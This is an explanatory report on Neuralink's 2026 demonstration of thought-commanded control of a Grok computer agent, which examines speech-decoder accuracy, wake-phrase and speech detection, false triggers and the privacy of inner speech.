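# Neuralink's link between its brain implant and the Grok agent: how thought-driven computer control works and how to judge it

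## What Neuralink showed in October 2026

Neuralink develops brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), which record brain activity and turn it into commands, text or speech for a device. On 29 October 2026 it published a video in which Kenneth Shock, who has a Neuralink brain implant, gives his computer a task without typing or speaking aloud. He thinks the words "Hey Neuralink" and then the task. An AI agent running on Grok, a family of AI models that Elon Musk's company xAI developed, then carries out the task on the computer.

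Shock has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling muscles, taking away movement and speech, often while the person can still form sentences mentally. He takes part in VOICE, Neuralink's early feasibility study of the implant for people who have lost speech. Drawing on Neuralink's statement, Ulaş (2026), in *Neuralink’ten Bilimkurgu Filmlerini Aratmayan Deney*, reports that engineers spent three days in his home building prototypes, trying each one with him and adjusting it to his feedback. Гоменюк (2026), in *В нейроинтерфейс Neuralink встроили чат-бот Grok*, calls this a hackathon, a short, intense period of software building.

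Musk founded Neuralink in 2016, according to Vance in *The Merge*. The first person to receive the implant, Noland Arbaugh, used it to move a cursor, as did later recipients. NIHR UCLH BRC's *First UK patient uses thought to control computer hours after Neuralink implant* describes a British patient who began moving a cursor the day after surgery in October 2025. In March 2026 Neuralink released a video of Shock, a man with ALS, talking through the implant. ForkLog's *Neuralink Patient Plays World of Warcraft Using Mind Control* explains that the software decodes phonemes (the smallest distinctive units of speech), combines them into words and plays the words in his original voice. A September video featured another man with ALS, Terry, whom Quintet (2026), in *ALS Patient Speaks Again After Neuralink Turns His Thoughts Into Spoken Words*, introduces as the third VOICE participant. Shock,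 not Terry, gave the October 2026 demonstration.

The exact date of the 72-hour session is uncertain. 凤凰网's *马斯克脑机接口最狠升级！Grok接入大脑，意念可操控AI了* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal, puts it a few days before publication. Antipov (2026), in *Grok начал получать команды от мозга. Neuralink показала экспериментальный интерфейс будущего*, reports that most of the new features came out of the session and that the engineers kept improving some of them in the following weeks. If Antipov is right, the session probably took place by mid-October, and a viewer of the video cannot tell which features worked at the end of the three days and which needed the extra time.

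### From a silent phrase to an open web page

Antipov and 凤凰网 agree on the order of events:

1. Shock silently says "Hey Neuralink" and goes straight on to the task. "Hey Neuralink" is a wake phrase: fixed words which mark what follows as an order to the agent.
2. The N1, Neuralink's wireless implant, records the activity of nerve cells in areas of the brain that deal with movement and speech. It has about 1,000 electrodes on thin threads.
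3. A decoder, the software that turns recorded brain activity into speech sounds and words, works out what he said.
4. The system passes the task to the Grok agent as a request.
5. The agent operates the computer.

In the first step, Shock's silent order to Grok could have been attempted speech, imagined speech or something in between. In attempted speech, a person tries to say words with muscles that no longer respond fully, while in imagined speech, also called inner speech, the person says the words in the mind without trying to move. Antipov describes signals that accompany an attempt to pronounce words, but 凤凰网 reports that Shock imagines saying them. Shock has practised both. Particle.news' *Neuralink Shows Brain Implant Turning Thought Into Spoken Words for ALS Patient* describes training in which he first spoke sentences aloud, then mouthed them silently, then only imagined them,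 so that the software could learn which patterns of activity went with which phonemes.

The last step sets the October prototype apart from Neuralink's earlier work. Grok here is a computer-use agent, an AI model that pursues a stated task by reading the screen and operating the computer itself. 凤凰网 compares this with cursor control, where a person has to supply every small movement and click by thought, perhaps dozens or hundreds for one job, and watch the whole time. With an agent, the person supplies one sentence and the agent works out the steps, so each decoded sentence achieves more even though the implant records no more than it did before.

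A misread sentence can make the agent take a series of actions that the user never wanted, whereas a misread cursor movement takes only a click or two to correct.

Neuralink's users had combined the implant with Grok before October 2026, but to draft text rather than to act on the computer. Futurism's *Nonverbal Elon Stan* describes an earlier recipient named Smith, who cannot speak and controls a cursor by thought. When a journalist sent him questions, Smith gave Grok some text of his own and had it write full answers for him to send. "I am responsible for the content, but I used AI to draft," he explained.

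The press describes only one small agent task, in which Grok took over the screen and opened YouTube. This is a sensible first test, since a mistake would do no harm and the user could undo it at once. It is also a weak test, because a person with a cursor BCI could open YouTube in a few clicks, and the task does not require the agent to choose between people, spend money, or send anything that cannot be recalled. It shows that the chain can run from end to end, but a video of a success is not evidence of how often the chain fails or on what tasks.

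### The other prototypes

The Grok link got the headlines, but most of the session went into features for talking and writing:

- Neural voice activity detection, software that judges from brain signals when the user is trying to speak, now starts and stops the decoder, a job that Shock used to do himself.
- A live display shows him how strong his brain signals are and how they are distributed, so that he can try different ways of silently pronouncing words and see which of them produces the most activity.
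- A special keyboard lets him dictate by thought into any app on his iPhone.
- A new correction tool offers likely alternatives above the keyboard when the decoder gets a word wrong.
- A shortcut on the lock screen lets him start speaking without first opening Bloom, Neuralink's phone app for its speech interface.
- A calling feature sends the synthetic voice from Bloom straight into the audio of a phone call, so that the other person hears it as they would hear any caller.
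- An optional spoken greeting warns the person at the other end that the caller uses assistive technology.

The Grok link brings the total to eight, the same number 凤凰网 gives. The match may be a coincidence, because 凤凰网 leaves out the greeting and includes a trip to a café, where Shock ordered a coffee through Bloom. Neuralink had been working on Bloom for months, not just during the three days.

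Shock used the calling feature to ring his wife, whom he had got to know over the phone. 凤凰网 reports that Neuralink counted the call among the most memorable moments of the week, and adds that calling was not the hardest feature to build. For someone in Shock's position, it may well be worth more than the agent, which is a reason not to judge the whole session by its most futuristic part.

### What is known about Shock

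Published accounts disagree about when Shock was diagnosed with ALS. Basenor's *Neuralink Helps ALS Patient Speak Again in His Own Voice*, a post on a vendor's blog, gives the year as 2024. 凤凰网 reports that he has lived with ALS for seven years, which would put the diagnosis in about 2019. A second post on the same blog, Basenor's *Neuralink VOICE Trial* (2026), makes the earlier date more likely. It reports that in March 2026 his wife, Cheryl, called the prospect of hearing him speak again after four years of silence "mind blowing", so the silence would have begun in about 2022. People with ALS can have trouble speaking before they are diagnosed, but two years of complete silence before a diagnosis is hard to believe.

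The most coherent reading is therefore that Shock was diagnosed in about 2019 and lost his speech in about 2022, but this is only an interpretation. 凤凰网 is not careful on this point either. It gives the same seven years for his diagnosis, his paralysis and the time since he last phoned his wife, which can hardly all have started together. Dates from Shock or his doctors would settle the question.

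"Silence" may not mean that Shock had no voice at all. If he spoke sentences aloud to train the decoder, as Particle.news reports, he could still produce some voice when the training began. Both claims can be true if other people could no longer understand his speech. The study's entry rules allow for this, since ClinicalTrialsFinder's *VOICE* lists severe speech impairment and impaired upper limb function among the conditions for taking part, and neither phrase means a total loss.

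It is also unclear how well Shock can use his hands. Губайловский, in *Компания Илона Маска Neuralink показала управление ИИ-агентом Grok с помощью мысли*, reports that the user formerly had to press a button to start the decoding and again to end it. 凤凰网 reports the same and adds that he pressed it by hand. It also calls him severely paralysed, yet describes him picking up his phone to call his wife. Antipov too writes that Shock had to switch speech recognition on manually each time, but "manually" could also mean using an on-screen button that he reached by some other means. Most likely, Shock keeps some movement, using it takes effort, and nobody has published how much movement he has.

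A patient who can press a button can stop an agent that has misunderstood him without relying on the decoder that caused the misunderstanding, which may not be possible for a patient who cannot move at all. To judge whether Shock's results would carry over to another patient, readers need to know which movements Shock can make reliably with the implant switched off, and how much of his speech his wife can understand without it.

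### The headlines and the record

Euronews headlined its report *Elon Musk'ın beyin çipi firması Neuralink, insan beynini Grok'a bağladı* (2026), Turkish for "Elon Musk's brain chip firm Neuralink connected the human brain to Grok". 凤凰网 went further and announced that the brain had become a native input for AI. This is partly right, because Shock did not have to touch a keyboard. But on Antipov's description, Neuralink's software converts the brain signals into a command before anything reaches the agent. If that is right, Grok receives much the same input as it would if somebody had typed the sentence. The new engineering is in producing the sentence and in letting a silent phrase trigger the agent.

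Antipov says the system learns to recognise particular intentions related to speech or controlling a device. It does not read everything that passes through Shock's mind. techyes' *Neuralink bcis bet* gives the physiological reason. When a person moves a finger, the brain sends signals to the finger muscles, and when a person talks, it sends similar signals to the tongue and the other muscles that form sounds. Cursor and speech implants pick up signals of this sort and use them to predict what the user is trying to do or say. On that account, a memory or passing worry that the person makes no effort to put into words is not the decoder's target. Imagined speech is harder to separate from private thought, because no attempt to move distinguishes a sentence that a person means to send from one that the person is merely thinking.

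Neuralink's claims about the Grok link were more modest than the coverage. Губайловский reports that the company calls it an early demonstration of how people might work with AI directly through a neural interface, and Antipov reports that the company regards the feature as an experimental prototype. Гоменюк writes that the test on the patient succeeded, but the source for that is Neuralink's post on the social network X. One participant used the prototype, the people who built it were there to help, and the company chose what to publish. This is not unusual for an early demonstration, but it means that the evidence so far comes from Neuralink, which has the most to gain.

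The implant is also some way from being a product. In March 2026, Basenor notes, Neuralink described its devices as investigational, not approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and not for sale. VOICE is a first look at whether the N1 is safe and whether it enables people to communicate, according to the description reproduced in TrialX's *VOICE*. A month before the Grok video, זרחין (2026) argued in *השבב של מאסק החזיר לחולה ALS את הקול* that a speech implant should be judged by years of use, not by videos. He pointed out that academic laboratories have been translating brain activity into speech for years, and that one patient in California has used such a system at home for more than two years.

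### Who owns Neuralink and Grok

By the time of the demonstration, Grok belonged to SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which announced in early February 2026 that it had acquired xAI. The acquisition reconciles reports that name different companies. Futurism's piece on Smith calls xAI the maker of Grok, while 凤凰网 assigns Grok to "SpaceXSI", a name that points to SpaceX.

It is more useful for a participant or an ethics board to know which legal entity receives the text of the task, and under what contract. Neuralink can provide both facts in writing, whatever that entity is called.

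Futurism wrote that Musk controls Neuralink, xAI and X, and asked whether he could be influencing the answers Smith drafted with Grok. It had no evidence that he was. It noted that Smith's inability to speak made it hard to tell his words from the model's. Shock's case involves actions as well as words. A company Musk controls decodes what Shock means to say, and a model from another Musk company selects the steps to carry it out.

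## Turning intended speech into text

The Grok agent acts on a sentence that Neuralink's decoder produces, and it can't check that sentence against the brain signals because it doesn't receive them. Neuralink has published little about how its decoder works. A group at the University of California, Davis, has published much more about a similar decoder, and its work is the best available guide to how Shock's silent sentence probably becomes text on his screen.

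### From brain activity to a sentence

The speech motor cortex, a strip of the brain's surface, sends commands to the lips, tongue, jaw and larynx. ALS breaks the pathway that carries these commands to the muscles, but the cortex can keep producing them.

The Davis group, Card and colleagues, described their decoder in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2024. Their participant was Casey Harrell, a man with ALS whose speech had become unintelligible. *A Lost Voice Regained*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the models they used. The whole process runs as follows:

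1. Electrodes in the speech motor cortex pick up the tiny electrical pulses that nerve cells give off when they fire.
2. Software cuts the recording into time bins, slices a few hundredths of a second long, and measures how active each electrode was in each one.
3. A neural network goes through the bins in order and estimates, moment by moment, how probable each phoneme is. The Davis group used a gated recurrent unit, a type of network that carries a running summary of earlier bins forward, so that it can take into account what came just before.
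4. A search program looks for words that fit those probabilities. It holds a dictionary spelled out in phonemes, along with statistics on which words tend to follow which, and it produces the 100 most likely sentences.
5. OPT, a large language model, scores the 100 candidates for how natural they are as English. The system combines this score with those from the two earlier steps and picks the winner.
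6. A text-to-speech model reads the winning sentence aloud. The group had tuned it on recordings of Harrell from before his illness, including podcasts.

Decoding phonemes first greatly reduces the training needed. English has only about 40 of them, so a participant can supply plenty of examples of each within an hour or two, whereas nobody could repeat every word in a large dictionary several times. Yehya, writing for the University of California, reports that the Davis system reached 99.6% word accuracy with a 50-word vocabulary after 30 minutes of training. In the second session, the group expanded the vocabulary to 125,000 words, and the system reached 90.2% accuracy after another 1.4 hours of training data.

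Accuracy fell when the vocabulary grew from 50 words to 125,000, even though the network had more data to learn from. Few of the 50 words sound alike, so an unclear phoneme rarely matters. In the larger vocabulary, nearly every word has others that differ from it by one sound, and the later steps have to choose between them. By the final session, the system had reached 97.5% accuracy.

### What Neuralink has disclosed

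Neuralink's public outline, which goes from phonemes to words to a synthetic voice, fits the Davis design. ForkLog adds that the system converts brain activity into text before producing the voice. Neuropod, a YouTube channel about the company, says in its video *Man Speaks Again w/ Neuralink Brain Chip* that the implant is in the speech motor cortex and sends data to a computer by Bluetooth.

These accounts omit the type of neural network, the amount of training data, and how often the engineers have to retrain the software, all of which an outsider would need to judge the decoder. They also leave out the language model. Neuralink almost certainly uses one, since it reports a vocabulary of 125,000 words and phonemes alone are often not enough to tell which of several similar words a person meant.

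It would be useful to know which kind of language model Neuralink uses. Paradromics' *Clinical Study*, an explainer from a rival BCI company, says that models that use more of the surrounding text can be more accurate and produce fewer hallucinations, meaning fluent text with no basis in what the person said. But some models need a lot of computing power and add a delay. According to 凤凰网, Neuralink built Bloom to fit its speech decoding system into a phone. If the language model has to run there too, it is probably smaller or slower than one a laboratory could use. Neuralink could instead run the model on a remote server, but then the user's words would leave the phone before anyone had heard them. TweakTown's *Elon Musk's Neuralink is now letting people talk with their minds*, which covers Shock's first public demonstration, lists real-time translation as an aim, so there was presumably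 a noticeable delay at that stage.

Even the number of electrodes is uncertain. The usual figure for the N1 is about 1,000, but Quintet reports that Terry, the third VOICE participant, has 3,000 recording channels in his speech motor region. He may have a newer version of the implant or more than one implant, or the report may be wrong. If the 3,000 figure is right, Terry's results may not be a good guide to Shock's, because more channels generally give a decoder more information.

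### Aloud, mouthed, imagined

Shock received his implant in January 2026 at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas, Neuropod reports. On his first day using it, the engineers gave him sentences to attempt and recorded his brain activity as he tried. Because they had chosen the sentences, they knew which phonemes he was trying to produce.

According to the video's narrator, he went through all three stages of training, from speaking aloud through mouthing to only imagining, within a month.

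Neuralink has not explained why it chose this order, but it may have wanted to start with the clearest examples. Full attempts probably produce the strongest activity, and the sound and lip movements show the engineers when each word begins and ends. Learning from these examples first would help the network interpret the activity as the movements shrink and finally disappear.

Progress was uneven. An engineer in the video says that Shock slowed down a little and tried to pronounce the individual sounds of his sentence, and that "we went from zero to 100 with the model". In a later session he mouthed sentences at half speed. Slower speech gives each phoneme more time bins and less overlap with its neighbours, so the improvement is not surprising. Some of it therefore came from Shock learning to use the decoder, and an account that credits only the software is incomplete.

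The third stage may be less like ordinary thinking than the word "imagined" suggests. An engineer in the video says the goal is for Shock to "intend to move his mouth" and for the BCI to decode his speech. After one success the team asks what was different, and the answer is more effort and "more intention". This sounds more like trying to speak while holding back the movement than like using an everyday inner voice. If Shock addresses Grok in the same way, his silent order is closer to attempted speech than most headlines implied, though no published account describes his October technique in enough detail to be sure.

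### Why imagined speech is harder

Scientific American's *New Brain Device Is First to Read Out Inner Speech* reports that imagined speech also activates the motor cortex, but less than attempted speech does. The article describes a study in the journal *Cell* with four participants, three with ALS and one who had had a brain stem stroke. All already had sensors in place from earlier research. They only had to think a sentence for it to appear on a screen in real time. The system had a vocabulary of 125,000 words, while earlier decoders of inner speech had managed a handful. The study is independent evidence that what Neuralink says Shock does is possible.

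One explanation for the overlap is that imagining a word involves preparing some of the movements for saying it. The pattern for an imagined *b* would then resemble the pattern for a spoken *b* but be fainter, and a decoder trained on attempted speech could work partly on imagined speech. The overlap also creates a risk that a decoder will pick up inner speech the person meant to keep private.

Imagined speech is hard to decode mostly because its signal is faint. Electrodes also record activity unrelated to the sentence, and this background does not shrink when the person imagines speaking without trying to move. As the useful signal gets weaker, the network becomes less able to tell phonemes apart. For example, it might assign the right phoneme a probability of 90% when the user speaks aloud but 40% when the user imagines speaking, with the remaining 60% spread over several wrong phonemes.

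Imagined speech is also harder to time than mouthed speech, where a camera can show roughly when each word occurred. Nobody else can tell whether a person imagining a sentence started late, skipped a word or let his mind wander, so the training data will contain mistakes that the engineers cannot find and remove. People may also imagine the same sentence differently from day to day, sometimes hearing it and sometimes feeling the mouth movements.

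An accuracy figure for a speech BCI therefore means little unless the reader knows how the participant produced the words. A result from mouthed speech does not show that the decoder works equally well on imagined speech.

### Watching the signal

A person cannot feel which way of imagining a word makes the nerve cells near the electrodes fire most. 凤凰网 describes the live display from the October session as a solution to this. The display is a form of neurofeedback, in which people learn to change their own brain activity by watching a measurement of it. It lets the user and the decoder adapt to each other.

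Neuralink was already showing signals live before October. Quintet writes that in the September video of Terry, the channels lit up when he tried to speak, and his first successful output was "hello world". The participant's use of the display to experiment seems to be new.

The idea is sensible, but more activity does not guarantee better decoding, because the decoder needs activity that differs between phonemes. Suppose Shock finds that imagining that he is tensing his whole jaw lights up most of the display. If this happens equally for *b*, *t* and *s*, the signal is stronger but the sounds are no easier to tell apart. A new technique also produces patterns that the network has not learned from, so accuracy might drop until the engineers retrain the network.

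The engineers could test whether the display helps by having Shock silently say the same set sentences with his old technique and with the one the display favours, after equal training on each, and counting the wrong words. The coverage of the session gives no such comparison. Until there is one, the display is best regarded as a promising training aid.

### Counting wrong words

Researchers usually measure a speech decoder by its word error rate (WER), the number of words wrongly substituted, left out or added, divided by the number of words the person intended:

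WER = (substitutions + omissions + additions) ÷ words intended

Suppose a user intends "Please ask my sister to bring the blue coat tomorrow", and the decoder writes "Please ask my doctor to bring the coat tomorrow night". It substituted "doctor" for "sister", left out "blue" and added "night". That is three errors in ten intended words, a WER of 30%. Papers and press releases often give word accuracy instead, which is roughly 100% minus the WER, so the Davis group's 97.5% corresponds to a WER of about 2.5%.

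The measure counts every error equally. Losing "blue" might bring the wrong coat, while writing "doctor" for "sister" sends the request to the wrong person. 江流川 (2026) points out in *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名* that a few wrong words may not matter much in a chat but could matter a great deal when a patient is reporting chest pain or refusing a treatment. He argues that, besides speed, hospitals should look at errors that change the meaning, delay, stability over time and how easily the patient can spot and correct mistakes.

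### Neuralink's October figures

On 28 October 2026, the day before the Grok video, Neuralink published its first numbers from VOICE. One participant had reached 75 words a minute in the first week, with a WER of 5.8% and a vocabulary of 125,000 words. 凤凰网's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026) reports that Nader Pouratian, who leads the study, had presented the data at the 2026 annual meeting of NEALS, a network of ALS research centres.

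Neuralink did not name the participant. It could be Shock, Terry or somebody else, and there is no good reason to attach the figures to the Grok demonstration. Accounts also differ on which week the figures come from. In the body of its article, 凤凰网 gives it as the first week of use, while 江流川 gives it as the first week after implantation. These may be different weeks, since Shock's first session came about a week after the operation.

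A WER of 5.8% is about one wrong word in 17, or roughly one every 14 seconds at 75 words a minute. If errors fell at random, about 55% of ten-word sentences and 74% of five-word commands to an agent would have no errors. Errors tend to cluster, so the share of error-free sentences would be higher than these estimates, but the remaining sentences would have more errors each.

Three university systems allow some comparison. The Stanford and San Francisco speeds in the table come from 江流川, and the Davis figures come from *A Lost Voice Regained*.

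| System | Words a minute | WER | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, 2023 | 62 | 23.8% | 125,000 |
| UC San Francisco, 2023 | 78 | about 25% | about 1,000 |
| UC Davis, 2024 | 31.6 | about 2.5% | 125,000 |
| Neuralink, 2026 | 75 | 5.8% | 125,000 |

By these numbers, Neuralink's participant was almost as fast as the fastest participant and made far fewer mistakes than those in 2023. Scientific American's *Brain-to-Speech Tech Good Enough for Everyday Use Debuts in a Man* (2024) explains that an error rate of around 25% limits how useful a speech BCI can be. If mistakes fell at random at that rate, only about one in 18 ten-word sentences would have none.

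The Davis system was more accurate than Neuralink's but less than half as fast, and its 2.5% WER comes from the final session. For a user's first week, a fairer comparison is the 9.8% WER the Davis system had after about two hours of training, which makes Neuralink's 5.8% impressive. Still, 江流川 is right that nobody should rank the systems from these figures, because the electrodes, vocabularies and tests all differed.

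Speed also depends on the participant. A decoder of this kind cannot output a sentence faster than the user attempts it, and ALS slows some people's attempts much more than others'. Shock got better results by slowing down. A decoder that would let Shock produce 40 words a minute might let a participant at an earlier stage of the disease produce 75. Both speeds are well below that of ordinary conversation, which is about 160 words a minute.

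The biggest gap in the figures is the lack of detail about the test, and there is no full paper yet. 凤凰网 notes that Neuralink did not say what kind of task the participant performed or give separate results for text and speech. 江流川 adds that outsiders don't know whether 75 is an average or a peak, or whether the participant had the sentences in advance.

Most likely it was a copying task, in which the participant attempts sentences that appear on a screen. To calculate a WER, researchers need to know which words the participant intended. They already know this in a copying task, but in free conversation they have to ask. Copying is also easier, because the participant does not have to pause to think of what to say and the sentences are usually well formed. Paradromics drew attention to this difference in September 2026, when it announced that its first participant had moved beyond copying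 to choosing her own words, answering open-ended questions and talking to her grandchildren in a live phone call.

The figures also don't show whether the participant voiced, mouthed or imagined the words. Shock took up to a month to move from speaking the words aloud to imagining them, so a result from any participant's first week may well come from voicing or mouthing, which are easier. We could learn little from such a result about the silent commands in the Grok video.

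The number of words in the test is also unclear. In a 200-word test, an error rate of 5.8% would mean about 12 mistakes, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 9% because of chance. The uncertainty would be small in a test of 5,000 words.

The published results may also be selective. VOICE had at least three participants by September, and Neuralink published figures for one of them. The study is meant to recruit about six people. Its main measure is safety, defined as harm from the device or the surgery in the 12 months after implantation, and speech performance is a secondary measure. Results from the same speech test for every participant, good or bad, would be much more informative than one participant's best week.

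Good results in the first week might not last, either. 江流川 recalls that in an earlier Neuralink trial some of the threads pulled back from the brain, leaving fewer working channels, although later software changes made up for some of the loss. The Davis group kept updating its decoder to maintain accuracy, and in a later study of Harrell's use at home it reported 99.2% accuracy on set sentences.

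### When a fluent sentence is wrong

A language model repairs many of the decoder's mistakes. It can also introduce new ones, and a small calculation with invented numbers shows how.

A user wants to say "Send Nan the bill". The tongue goes to the same place for *n* as for *d*, so the brain activity for the two sounds may look similar. Suppose that the signal is weak and the network gives *n* a probability of 55% and *d* 45%. Suppose also that the language model rates "Send Dan the bill" as four times as likely as "Send Nan the bill", because Dan was the commoner name in the text it learned from. The decoder multiplies the two:

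- Nan: 0.55 × 1 = 0.55
- Dan: 0.45 × 4 = 1.80

The decoder writes "Send Dan the bill", although the brain signal favoured Nan. If the signal were clear, say 95% for *n* and 5% for *d*, the scores would be 0.95 and 0.20, and the decoder would write "Nan". Real decoders compare many more candidates and adjust how much weight each part carries, but they too depend more on what people usually write when the signal is weaker.

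This is a particular worry for imagined speech, where the signal is weakest, and for anything unusual a user wants to say, such as a rare surname, a technical term, a joke, or an instruction that goes against what most people would want.

A better language model usually lowers the error rate, but the remaining errors are harder to notice. Without a language model, a wrong guess tends to look wrong, as in "Send nuh the bell." A language model might turn that into "Send Dan the bill," which is good English and a reasonable request, so a relative or an AI agent reading it would have no reason to doubt it, even if the user meant something else.

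So the user has to catch mistakes by comparing the text on the screen with what he meant. That takes attention, and time between the decoding and whatever happens next. NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* reports that Harrell could rate the accuracy of each statement and correct it by controlling a cursor. If a system speaks or acts as soon as it has a sentence, the user learns of a mistake only when everyone else does.

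The software could make checking easier by highlighting doubtful words. It already has scores for the alternatives, so it could mark any word that scored only slightly higher than another, or that the language model chose over a better match to the brain signal. In the example, it would highlight "Dan" and offer "Nan" beside it. Shock's correction tool offers similar alternatives, but the published descriptions do not cover how it chooses them or whether it marks doubtful words that look correct.

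A clinician or an ethics board can check how much a system relies on its language model by asking for the phoneme error rate, which measures errors in the decoded sounds before the language model corrects them. If that rate is high and the word error rate (WER) is low, the language model is correcting many of the errors, and the system will probably perform worse when the user says something unexpected.

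A family can run a rougher test at home. Someone writes a dozen ordinary sentences and a dozen strange but grammatical ones, such as "The nurse parked her piano in the soup", and mixes them together. The user then attempts each one, using the system as he normally does. If the ordinary sentences come out well but the strange ones keep turning into something sensible, the family knows to check unusual requests with extra care.

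## Detecting speech and the wake phrase

A running decoder produces words whether or not the user is trying to say anything, so something has to start and stop it. Until the October session, Shock did this himself with a button. 凤凰网 points out that this is awkward because ALS takes away the movement needed to use the button. ALS also gets worse, so a user who can use the button this year may not be able to next year.

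Neuralink's prototype replaces the button with two automatic decisions. The software detects whether Shock is trying to speak, and then whether his words begin with "Hey Neuralink", which marks them as an order to the agent rather than a remark to his wife. An error in the first decision puts stray words on a screen or cuts off a sentence, while an error in the second can give the agent an order the user never intended.

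### Speech or silence

Neuralink calls the first part neural voice activity detection. According to 凤凰网, it continuously monitors the implant's signal to distinguish a resting brain from one preparing to speak, starts the decoder within milliseconds and stops it when the speech ends. Neuralink has not published the method or its error rate.

The best-documented detector of this kind comes from the University of California, San Francisco. Silva, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Implications of shared motor and perceptual activations on the sensorimotor cortex*, tested it with two people who had lost their speech to brainstem strokes. Their electrodes lay on the surface of the brain, unlike the N1's threads, and they used a vocabulary of only ten words. The detector worked like this:

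1. A neural network read the brain signal 200 times a second and estimated the probability of each of five states: silence, preparing to speak, speaking, listening and reading.
2. Software averaged the latest estimates, so that a momentary blip counted for little.
3. If the averaged probability of speech stayed above a threshold for half a second, the software marked the start of an attempt. If it then stayed below the threshold for half a second, the software marked the end.
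4. A second network examined about four seconds of signal around the start. It accepted the attempt only if it put the probability of real speech above 65%.
5. The word decoder ran on the attempts that passed.

The half-second rule makes 凤凰网's "milliseconds" look optimistic, unless Neuralink can decide on much less evidence. Even with a delay, the system need not miss the first word. The San Francisco system kept the signal from just before each detected start of speech, and a similar buffer would preserve the "Hey" in "Hey Neuralink".

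The system detected 95.6% of one participant's attempts and 98.0% of the other's. It made one false detection in the main test, when the first participant laughed. It made none in the 63 minutes the participants spent reading articles or listening to podcasts, or in the six minutes one of them spent silently recalling memories.

These results are good, but the test was short. As a rough statistical rule, when a test finds no errors, the true rate could plausibly be as high as three divided by the amount tested. For a 63-minute test, that is nearly three errors an hour, which would be a nuisance in a system that someone uses all day.

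The group could count missed attempts because one participant made audible sounds and the other moved her face. If a user does neither, nobody else can tell that the system has missed an attempt. Training is also harder without outward signs, because the engineers don't know exactly when each attempt began. *Real-time detection of spoken speech from unlabeled ECoG signals*, a pilot study with one participant who has ALS, addresses this problem by training a detector on recordings in which nobody has marked the speech.

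### Other people's words

Speaking is easier to distinguish from rest than from listening, because brain areas that control speech also respond when a person hears it.

Schippers, Vansteensel and colleagues (2025), in *Don't put words in my mouth*, measured how often this causes a decoder to detect speech falsely. Five epilepsy patients with temporary electrodes spoke and mimed syllables such as "do", "re" and "mi", and the researchers trained one decoder on the spoken syllables and another on the mimed ones. In a separate task, the patients sat still and watched a video of a woman pronouncing the same syllables. On average, the spoken-syllable decoder classified 37% of the syllables they heard as their own speech, and the mimed-syllable decoder 28%. The rate for the spoken-syllable decoder ranged from 4% to 93% across patients.

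The decoders also raised false alarms in the pauses between the heard syllables, so hearing was not the only cause. Signal drift between recordings was probably part of the reason. Adjusting for each recording's resting level lowered the averages to 21% and 16%. These patients could speak normally and the test used single syllables, so the percentages are a poor forecast for Shock. But they do show that the training data must include listening.

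Silva and colleagues found the same when they trained the detector only on speech attempts and removed the second check. False detections during the long reading and listening sessions rose to as many as one every 27 seconds for one participant and one every three minutes for the other.

The agent might wake when the user hears "Hey Neuralink", whether a visitor or the synthetic voice says it. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, published in *Cell*, Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025) asked participants to say, imagine, hear and read the same seven words. For one woman, software identified the words 92% of the time when she heard them and 80% of the time when she tried to say them.

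A family can check this in a few minutes. Someone says the phrase aloud 20 times while the user only listens, and then the user reads it on a screen 20 times without trying to say it. The agent should not wake in any of the 40 trials.

### Private inner speech

Kunz and colleagues also tested how much of people's inner speech a speech implant can pick up. In one participant, the neural patterns for imagined words were about half as strong as those for attempted words. A decoder trained only on attempted speech could still decode imagined sentences better than chance in all three people tested, so excluding imagined speech from the training data does not prevent a decoder from picking it up.

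Those participants were asked to imagine sentences. To test whether spontaneous inner speech could also be detected unintentionally, the researchers set tasks that tend to prompt it, without telling anyone to use words.

In one task, a woman with ALS memorised three arrows and then moved a joystick in those directions. While she waited to move, activity in her speech motor cortex predicted each of the three directions better than chance. This did not happen with a single arrow, or when she remembered a drawn shape, so she was probably repeating something like "up, right, up" to herself. In another task, two participants counted coloured shapes in a crowded grid. A decoder limited to number words produced numbers that tended to rise as they counted.

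The decoder did much worse with freer thinking. When the researchers asked the same two people to think of things such as a favourite film quotation or the words of a song, it produced an average of 22 words per prompt for one and nine for the other. Most of the output was gibberish with an occasional plausible phrase, and the researchers could not decode complete, intelligible sentences. They withheld the text, partly because they could not tell whether it matched what the participants had thought.

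When the researchers asked the two participants to clear their minds, the decoder still produced about five or six words each time. These words would tell an eavesdropper nothing, but an agent might try to act on them. The risk of harm depends on how well the system keeps such words from reaching the agent.

Kunz and colleagues tried two ways of keeping inner speech out of the decoder's output. In the first, they trained a decoder on attempted and imagined speech but labelled every imagined sentence as silence. The decoder remained accurate on attempted speech and mostly output silence for imagined speech. It could separate the two because trying to speak adds a distinct component to brain activity, which the researchers call the motor-intent dimension. They found this component even in a man who could move only his eyes. They tested this training method only on recordings, not in live use.

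This method would suit Shock only if he gives his orders by attempted speech. If he only imagines them, a decoder that treats imagined speech as silence will ignore them along with his private thoughts. The engineers' requests for "more intention" suggest that his technique involves some attempt to move, so the method might work for him.

Some users will want to give up attempted speech because it is tiring. In *Implantable BCIs for Restoring Communication*, slides for the German Ethics Council, Willett quotes a participant who compares attempting to speak to being "stuck in quicksand". The researchers tried a keyword as a second method for those users.

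### A keyword in the mind

The software suppressed all output unless the user first thought "chittychittybangbang". The researchers chose the word because it has a complicated sound and rarely comes up otherwise. One participant, the woman from the arrow task, silently said 40 sentences once with the keyword and once without it, following a symbol on the screen. The system responded correctly in 79 of the 80 trials (98.75%).

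Willett calls this "password protection" and describes user agency as "a solvable engineering problem". The result supports some optimism, but it provides little evidence about how often a keyword would trigger by accident over a normal day. Only 40 trials lacked the keyword, so even if none of them triggered the system, the true false-wake rate could be as high as about 7%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 such trials without a false wake. The participant was also working through sentences on cue from a 50-word vocabulary, and the language model assigned equal probability to a sentence with the keyword and one without it, whereas in daily life nearly all sentences would lack it.

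I found no live test of a thought keyword in people larger than the Stanford demonstration, which had one participant. *Brain-to-Language Decoding*, a September 2026 review of the field, still cites that demonstration.

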